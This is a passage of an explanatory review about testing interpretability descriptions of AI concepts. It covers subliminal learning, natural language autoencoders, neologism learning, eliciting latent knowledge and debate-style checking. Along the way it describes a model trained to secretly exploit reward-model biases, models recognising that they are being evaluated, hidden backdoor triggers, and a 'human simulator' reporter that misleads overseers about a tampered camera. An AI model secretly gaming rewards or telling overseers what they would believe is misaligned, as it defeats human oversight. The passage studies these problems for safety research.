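Cloud and colleagues (2025) found cases of this, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to display some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on the numbers, which contain no reference to the trait. The student sometimes picks up the trait anyway, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!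 Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers also found it in smaller Qwen and Gemma models.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally didn't pass between models built on different base models. They argue that when student and teacher start from the same weights, imitating the teacher's output on almost anything pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models. If the effect does depend on the training method, it may be less widespread than it first seemed, but anyone who relies on transfer as a test would have to rule out the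 training method as the cause.

Subliminal learning is a problem for validation because something other than the content of a lesson can change the student. Suppose a researcher thinks that a direction in a model represents questions. She collects questions, has the model answer them, and trains a student on the answers. If the student then behaves more like the teacher, this doesn't validate the description she used to choose the examples, because training on the teacher's number sequences might have had the same effect.

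AlphaZero's student was an earlier version of its teacher, so the two were closely related. Comparing students trained on prototypes with students trained on random positions gives some protection against hidden influence from the teacher, because both groups learned from the same teacher's outputs. Any influence carried by all those outputs should appear in both groups. The comparison would not remove a hidden influence that happened to be stronger in the prototypes.

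Researchers could get better evidence by teaching a student network whose design and starting weights differ from the teacher's. For chess, a natural candidate is Lc0, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. They could also compare the lesson with one from the same teacher whose examples were chosen using a wrong description of the concept. After the lesson, they could look for a matching direction in the student's activations and use interchange interventions to test whether the student's moves depend on it. Agreement on the best move wouldn't show this, because the student could arrive at the same move through a different computation.

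### What teachability selects

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which they demonstrate by teaching it to another agent and showing that it helps the agent solve a task. This definition suits their aim of teaching people better chess, but it is less suited to validation because a variable could matter a great deal to AlphaZero and still not count as a concept if the student couldn't learn it. The student also had to improve after 50 passes through a small set of positions, so this test would reject a concept that a network could learn only from millions of examples.

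The lessons for people filtered the concepts further. Players had a fixed amount of time and learned in only one way, by seeing positions and AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues suggest that unlimited time, or the chance to try moves and see AlphaZero's replies, might have led to deeper insights. They also expect that less expert players would need to be taught in other ways. A new word might also help some learners. A lesson may therefore fail because of the examples, the time allowed, the learner or the scoring, even if the concept is real.

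When teaching succeeds against proper controls, it is good evidence that people can learn a useful concept from the examples. Schut and colleagues say in their abstract that the grandmasters' improvement suggests that the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding". Their procedure was most likely to find concepts there, because it looked for plans that the best players didn't yet use but could learn from a few puzzles. If AlphaZero also relies on plans that no grandmaster could ever learn, those plans would score much like meaningless vectors in such a study.

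## Machine-written descriptions tested by reconstruction

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from positions and moves, so their lessons didn't test any description of those concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that does test descriptions. It trains one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description's score depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

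Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Nobody has to recognise the concept to score the reconstruction, so this test looks suitable for concepts that no human holds.

### From an activation to text and back

Both parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, which researchers call the target. Training repeats these steps:

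1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in a place where it would normally receive a word. It then writes four or five short snippets of text describing it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets and produces a list of numbers of the same length.
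4. The researchers measure the squared distance between this list and the original activation. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small distances.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If **h** is an activation, **ĥ** its reconstruction and **h̄** the average activation, then

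$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

where E means the average over many activations. Take the question with activation (3, 1, 4) and the statement with activation (4, 1, −3). Their average is (3.5, 1, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 12.5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, −2), the squared errors are 4 and 1, with an average of 2.5. The FVE is 1 − 2.5/12.5 = 0.8. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

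### Why the descriptions are readable

The objective doesn't require the text to be readable. A string of nonsense would score just as well as a sentence if the reconstructor had learned which activation it stood for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that starting from plain copies of the target worked poorly, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even though the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

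They therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and summarized the features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders in the paper.

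Claude wrote the summaries from the text without seeing the activations. Its prompt suggested kinds of feature to mention, such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. The researchers admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting from the style it learned at the start. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose the verbalizer learns to write a certain word half the time at some point in a description, and the other words become less likely in proportion. The divergence is about 0.14 if the word's original probability was one in four, and about 6.2 if it was one in a million.

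The tool is therefore designed to produce human-style descriptions, which is sensible because people have to read them. But this also means that readable output is not evidence that the network's concepts resemble ours. The garbled text was probably a private code rather than a good account of unfamiliar concepts, but the penalty would discourage both.

### What the descriptions have helped to find

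Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this was a plan, the researchers changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", with matching changes to related words. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version, took the difference Δ, and added it to the real activation:

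$$\mathbf{h}\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made Claude more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edit didn't mention the choice it affected. The user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction. The behaviour was fragile,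 though, and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

Researchers also use the method to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's internal representation that it is being tested. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure went up when the researchers steered Claude towards evaluation awareness and down when they steered it away. Making the test questions more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

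Šekrst and Geld reply that a state recording how artificial the prompt is, or that it has the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way. They think the experiments show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. The evidence is therefore better for the claim that the state exists than for the claim about what it represents.

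In the auditing task, an AI agent had to find out why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe. The researchers had taught it about supposed biases in the reward model (the system that scores a model's answers during training) and trained it to secretly exploit them. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other interpretability tools found it less than 3% of the time.

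This is useful for auditing, but it does not establish that the verbalizer got the motive from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the specially trained model, so its weights already contained the knowledge about biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than an activation contains.

### One false claim in a good description

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend focusing on general themes, especially those that recur over several words, rather than on individual claims. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

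*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how well reconstruction distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. The test used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. For each activation, the reconstructor received several candidate descriptions, and Denamganaï checked which one produced the closest match. The original description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

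He then had another language model write fluent rival descriptions that changed one, two or four claims and kept nearly all the other words. The original beat these only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a single claim was changed, it won 60% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%. In one case, the rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and kept the other eight claims.

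The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light rewording, all claims kept | 1.78 degrees |
| Replaced with the description of another activation | 23.86 degrees |

A true description in slightly different words damaged the reconstruction more than a false one in almost the same words. A human reader would probably do even worse at this task, because the test compares each reconstruction with the real activation, which a reader doesn't have.

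Interpreting these figures requires assuming that the original descriptions were true. If the verbalizer had invented "trademark", replacing it with "copyright" would swap one false claim for another, and there would be no reason to expect the original to score better. Such cases may explain part of the poor result. Denamganaï also tested only claims that one can check against the conversation, not claims about the model's plans or intentions.

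Another test on a Qwen autoencoder supports the same conclusion. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. He treats the 2% as a lower bound because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

### Starting from false summaries

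Other researchers tested in 2026 how much the result depends on Claude's starting summaries. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the instructions for writing the summaries. In one version, Claude ended every summary by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to copy this sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes doesn't help reconstruction.

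In another version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. The researchers compared the result with an autoencoder that had a normal start, using Claude Opus 4.8 to judge how many claims were true of the text:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
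| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders produced rival English descriptions of the same activations. They ended up with almost the same FVE, so the reconstruction test barely distinguishes them, even though one made about ten times as many true claims as the other.

One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn, much as a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher's number sequences.

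The researchers used a small model and little training data. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about details. So a larger model may be much more accurate, even though the Opus autoencoder's FVE of 0.61 was lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures follow from what the test rewards. Their example is a description with two parts. The first identifies a state as active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", which may be all the reconstructor needs. The second explains the state's role as the model's decision to soften bad news. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the change in wording affected the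 reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld accept that words about a state's function can change the reconstruction, and changing "rewarded" to "penalized" did change Claude's answers. But any other words that produced the same reconstruction, including false ones, would get the same score. The evidence about what the state does came from steering Claude and watching its answers, which is an intervention and a stricter test than reconstruction.

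They suggest an easy way to combine reconstruction with steering. Researchers would edit the part of the description that explains the state, then rebuild the activation. If the reconstruction didn't change, they would mark that part as unverified. If it did, they would steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changed as the explanation predicts. This is practical for familiar concepts, but for a concept nobody holds, somebody would still have to work out what behaviour the description predicts.

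### Repairs from July to November

Dingeto's repair, published in July, gives the target model a second training goal that keeps chosen facts easy for a simple probe to read from its activations. For small models trained on artificial stories, where he knew every fact, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly. For Pythia-160M, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time. People have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't make an unknown concept readable.

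Dingeto's experiments with artificial stories also produced a useful check for private codes. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. When he replaced it with a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's descriptions, the false wording mostly stopped mattering, while the true claims still helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly.

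In August 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposed scoring individual candidate concepts instead of generating a whole description. One of its checks swaps the activation but keeps the same candidates, to see whether their ranking changes. This comes closer to testing a specific claim, but only concepts that can be put into words can be candidates.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure on three open models in September. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but in this study it rose as reconstruction improved. The paper also shows that the score can fail to reward the verbalizer for a more precise description. Suppose a vague description fits four activations that differ in a single number, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2. The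 reconstructor's best guess is the average, 0, and the average squared error is 2.5. A more precise description might distinguish −1 and 1 from −2 and 2, but the best guess for each pair is still 0, and the average squared error is still 2.5. The paper proposes a variant called Flow-NLA, which goes beyond reconstructing a single point.

Denamganaï suggests including the comparison with rivals in training by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that rule out false alternatives. This would address the problem most directly, but it requires true and false descriptions to train on, and those are easiest to get for claims people can already check.

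*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) reported that the descriptions show a consistent structure on word analogies. The autoencoders also worked on lightly retrained versions of the same model with little loss of FVE. The analogies provide useful evidence beyond the reconstruction score, but they again rely on familiar words.

In November, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presented the broadest set of repairs. Mossing works at Anthropic and was also an author of the original paper. The new verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations from earlier in the text. In a short final stage of training, a language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Together, the changes improved results on most of the paper's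 tests, and the final stage made the descriptions considerably more accurate about the text. When this reward was used throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

The factual reward had a drawback that matters for unfamiliar concepts. Bazzani and Mossing also added concepts directly to the target's activations, and the verbalizer was worse at reporting them after the final stage. A judge that checks claims against the text gives no credit for reporting something that is only in the activations, and it would likewise give none for reporting a concept that no human holds.

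Reconstruction can improve while the descriptions become less useful. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and the verbalizer had to mention a method that Qwen might have used. The verbalizer's scores rose early in training and later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving.

### What may not go into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't express it in language. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, which the model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They call the concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have been an obstacle in their audits so far. But they found things in those audits by reading descriptions, a method that would miss anything the descriptions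 left out.

Research on what models are ready to report suggests that their reports might leave out a lot. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a technique called the Jacobian lens to find the representations that a model is ready to put into words, which they call the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic reports that it is smaller in magnitude than other representations but affects how the model performs on reasoning tasks. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Most of what a language model does, including writing grammatically and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the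 J-space.

Something a model isn't ready to report may still be possible to describe. People follow grammar rules that they can't state but linguists often can. Similarly, a trained verbalizer can report things that the target model can't. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language and when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. However, these properties have ordinary names, so the experiment couldn't reveal a property that has none.

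We also can't use the FVE to measure how much is inexpressible. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, but the missing part could be noise, or information that didn't fit into a short description. A high FVE is also weak evidence that everything important was put into words, partly because the reconstructor is a copy of the target's early layers. Some descriptions quote part of the original text, and those layers may recompute an unfamiliar variable from the quotation. The reconstructor would then recover the variable even though no word in the description referred to it.

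Researchers could look for inexpressible information in what the reconstructions leave out. They could subtract each reconstruction from its activation, search the differences for directions that reappear with separately trained autoencoders, and ablate those directions to see whether the target network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour changed and longer descriptions still failed to recover the directions, they would be good candidates for variables that the network uses but the verbalizer can't put into words, though the search wouldn't reveal what those variables stand for.

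## New words, and AI systems as checkers

If a network uses a variable that no existing word describes, people can invent a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that understanding AI will require such new words, or neologisms. Some would name machine concepts that people lack, and others would teach machines human concepts. Without a short name, people have to describe a concept in full whenever they mention it. A name also lets them combine it with other concepts, as "houseboat" combines "house" and "boat". The word shouldn't be too specific or too general. Nobody needs a word for the precise placement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" covers so much that it conveys little.

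One objection is that a word explains nothing unless people share the concept behind it. If a researcher names a direction "blick", her colleagues can refer to it but know no more about it than before. Hewitt and colleagues concede that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They would call a new word a success if people can use it to tell the model something useful, such as what kind of answer they want.

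Like "spin" in physics, "blick" could acquire content from the laws that researchers find, but the experiments would do the work, not the name.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and then asked it what they meant:

1. They added a token to the vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the model, started as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate" or "single".
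2. They collected questions ending in "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each came with an answer that showed the concept and an ordinary answer that didn't.
3. They adjusted the new embedding until the model favoured the answers with the concept. Every other number in the model stayed fixed.
4. They asked the model to describe the new word or list synonyms for it, which they call self-verbalization.
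5. They put the description or synonym in place of the new word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The score is the share of the gap between ordinary and training answers that a word or description closes:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{x-x_{\text{ordinary}}}{x_{\text{training}}-x_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where x is a measurement such as the average number of sentences. A score above 100% means that the effect was even stronger than in the training answers.

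| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A single new embedding can control varied behaviour, and the long descriptions often work nearly as well. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found similar control in Mistral 7B. Their new words closed 95.5% of the gap for short answers and 69.2% for child-friendly answers. Ordinary English instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so the new words had little or no advantage for concepts that already have names. When asked about the word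 for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes made up words, including "poornessily".

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closer to an unfamiliar concept in one experiment, where they trained a new word on answers that a stronger Gemini model gave a higher probability than a reference answer. People can't reliably see this property, but a computer can calculate it. When the researchers used the new word to ask for such answers, 67% qualified, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. This shows that researchers can teach and test a word without a person recognising what it refers to, though they had to define the property first.

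### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained on single-sentence answers, it claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "void" and "lack". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that the researchers first took "lack" for a failure. They then asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer". One reply reduced a tiramisu recipe to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to the training answers' average of 1.2.

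The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that looks odd or unrelated to people but has the same effect on a model as the new word. A reader who saw only "lack" would be unlikely to predict short answers, although someone who already knows the result can find a connection, since a short answer lacks detail. Anyone who believed the story about Ancient Greek would have learned something false.

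The phrase "give me a ... answer" alone didn't cause the effect, because "record" left the length unchanged. But "text" closed 60% of the gap, so "lack" may not be very unusual. Trying a few hundred random words would show how many shorten Gemma's answers.

Some of the other synonyms may come from the starting embedding instead of what training added. The word for wrong answers started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Researchers could check this by training the same concept from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that reappear.

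A long description can score well and still mislead. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, higher than the new word. Its instructions were to be overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused, or else unhelpful and brief, and often to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. But the training answers were produced by an instruction to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect, which doesn't require random characters. The score measured only how incorrect the answers were, so it couldn't distinguish a plausible false answer from gibberish.

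Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these descriptions from Gemma's replies to twelve questions about each new word, and those replies could show the concept as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the word about "like", Gemini based its description on how often Gemma used "like", not on Gemma's statements about the word.

Plug-in evaluation therefore shows that a text has a similar effect on the model in the respect the researchers measured. To find out whether the text also informs people, the researchers would have to give it to readers and ask them to predict the model's answers.

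### Asking a system that has the concept

If "lack" means something to Gemini that it doesn't mean to us, Gemini may be a better judge of Gemma's concepts than we are. But then we would have to trust a judge whose reasons we can't follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why training alone may not produce a judge we can trust.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the camera will show if the system takes certain actions. The owners add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two quite different reporters would do equally well:

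- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer "yes" if the diamond is safe and "no" if a thief visibly carries it off. If a thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". People watching the video would also answer "yes", so they can't supply a correct label for this case. If they mislabel even a few such cases during training, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

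Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved formal versions of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training, and would keep doing so under any change of conditions, simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The second result applies to any training method that has no preference between equally capable systems, but it doesn't establish how often simulators would appear in practice.

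One proposed way to make training favour honesty, described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it each time how good the oversight is, and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model still has to generalise correctly from the evaluators used in training to the ideal one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that for the best models, one stated probability gives over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many responses. This consistency offers little reassurance about honesty, because a human simulator could be just as consistent.

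The theorems concern feedback that depends only on behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer from a model's internal activations even when its output was wrong. The researchers knew the right answers, though, so they could tell which probes worked.

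The diamond is also a familiar object. Even if the predictor represents the room as a list of what is at each point in space, a simple function can turn that list into "the diamond is on the pedestal". But when no human holds a concept, the translator has no human concept to translate it into. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people and the system use the same variables.

Suppose a company trains an AI reviewer on descriptions that people have marked as right or wrong. People can mark only descriptions of concepts they understand. When the reviewer gets a description of an unfamiliar concept, it might judge whether the description is correct, or whether people would find it convincing. In the second case, the reviewer is applying a hidden test of whether people would recognize the concept.

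### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has since turned to explanations that nobody needs to understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations in a formal language that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate properties of the network's behaviour, such as how often it will do something catastrophic.

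Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the algorithm can multiply their probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million runs, while finding one catastrophe by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. The algorithm G receives the network's weights θ, the explanation π, a context c and a tolerance ε. With about as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network M, it should satisfy

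$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

Here x is a random input, E is an average and Var is the variance. If the network answers yes and no about equally often, the variance is 0.25. If the algorithm has as much time as 10,000 runs take, ε is 0.01 and the algorithm's typical error should be at most 0.005.

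The context c prevents the explanation from just containing the answer, which would be possible if the algorithm had to estimate only one number. ARC therefore requires good estimates for contexts chosen at random. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, its estimates may not rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones.

This comes closer than most interpretability research to a test with no human reader. But it scores estimates of behaviour, and an explanation could pass without specifying what any one variable stands for. The algorithm also receives the network's weights, so its success doesn't show that the explanation would be enough on its own.

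The practical results are still modest. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) lists among the best results an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, more efficiently than sampling. The guarantee holds on average over untrained networks with random weights. The center has since opened a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve such estimates. *Low probability estimation* reports earlier work on small transformers, in which methods that used the network's internals beat naive sampling but did worse than methods that treated the network as a black box.

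To explain a trained network, somebody has to find the structure that learning has put there and express it. Michael Winer, who wrote the June overview, admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC also hopes to detect when a network reaches a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, but he writes that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the concern that an explanation of limited length has to leave something out. If it covers only what matters for the network's ordinary performance, it could omit a rarely used variable that matters a great deal for safety.

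### Judges weaker than the systems they judge

Other proposals keep a judge who can't do the task but may be able to check an argument about it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes to the judge. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't. Human judges answered 60% of questions about the story correctly without a debate and 88% after one, while language models acting as judges answered 48% and 76% correctly.

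These judges understood the concepts in the text but didn't have access to the text itself. In a debate about blick, the debaters would have to reduce their disagreement to something the judge can check, such as which of two answers a network will give after a particular swap. The researchers could then carry out the swap. If the debaters don't do this, the judge may just favour the account that sounds more familiar.

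Prover-verifier training makes solutions easier for a weak checker to verify. In a 2024 OpenAI study, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in ways that convinced a smaller model, the verifier. They also trained the prover to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and trained the verifier to catch them. After this training, people with little time could also judge the prover's helpful solutions more accurately.

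The verifier learned from problems with known answers. For descriptions of unfamiliar concepts, researchers could use the results of interventions as the known answers. The method would still favour concepts that a small verifier can handle.

### What makes a checker independent

Adding more checkers helps less when they share a blind spot. If each of three checkers misses 10% of false descriptions, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% will get past all three. But if 5% of false descriptions fall in a blind spot the checkers share, about 5% will get past all three, and adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

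Using a checker that was trained differently reduces this risk. Gemma and Gemini agreed about "lack", but Google made both, so they may have learned the association from similar data or through similar methods. A model from another company would be a better check, though it would probably have been trained on much of the same text.

A checker should also use the description to predict what the network will do on new inputs, and record its predictions before seeing the results. Otherwise it can reinterpret a vague description to fit whatever happened. The researchers also need to know how well the checker would have predicted without the description. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents predicted how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript,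 so even if the tools produced true statements, they didn't improve the predictions.

Finally, researchers could test a checker by taking descriptions that have passed strict tests, planting an error in one claim of each, and counting how many of the errors it catches. They should also count how many sound descriptions it rejects, since a checker that rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false descriptions and accepts 90% of true ones. If half the descriptions it receives are false, 10% of those it accepts will be false. If 90% are false, which is plausible when a search produces many poor candidates, half of those it accepts will be false.

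Researchers can plant only errors they can think of, and they mostly understand familiar concepts. A checker that catches planted errors in explanations of "trademark" and "copyright" may not catch errors in an explanation of a new word like "blick".

### Outcomes that anyone can check

If a second AI system checks the first, we may want a third to check the second. The chain can end when a checker predicts something that people can observe without having the concept. For blick, that could work as follows:

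1. One system writes a description of the direction.
2. A checker with different training reads only the description and predicts which of two answers the network will give after each of 200 new swaps.
3. The same checker makes the predictions again without the description, and once more with a wrong description of similar length.
4. The researchers store all the predictions, carry out the swaps and count the matches.

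Suppose the checker gets 160 of 200 predictions right with the description, 104 without it and 101 with the wrong one. The person counting doesn't need to understand blick, or to trust either system's account of its reasoning. The result is good evidence that the description contains information about how the network uses the direction. It doesn't rule out rival descriptions that would lead to the same 200 predictions.

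Friedl and colleagues give Neptune as an example of a hidden variable that people later observed. The planet is invisible to the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position. Anyone at the telescope could confirm that something was there, including people who couldn't have followed the calculation.

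The system under test must not be able to fake the observation. Because the thief has tampered with the video, the owners of the vault learn little by watching it again and have to open the vault.

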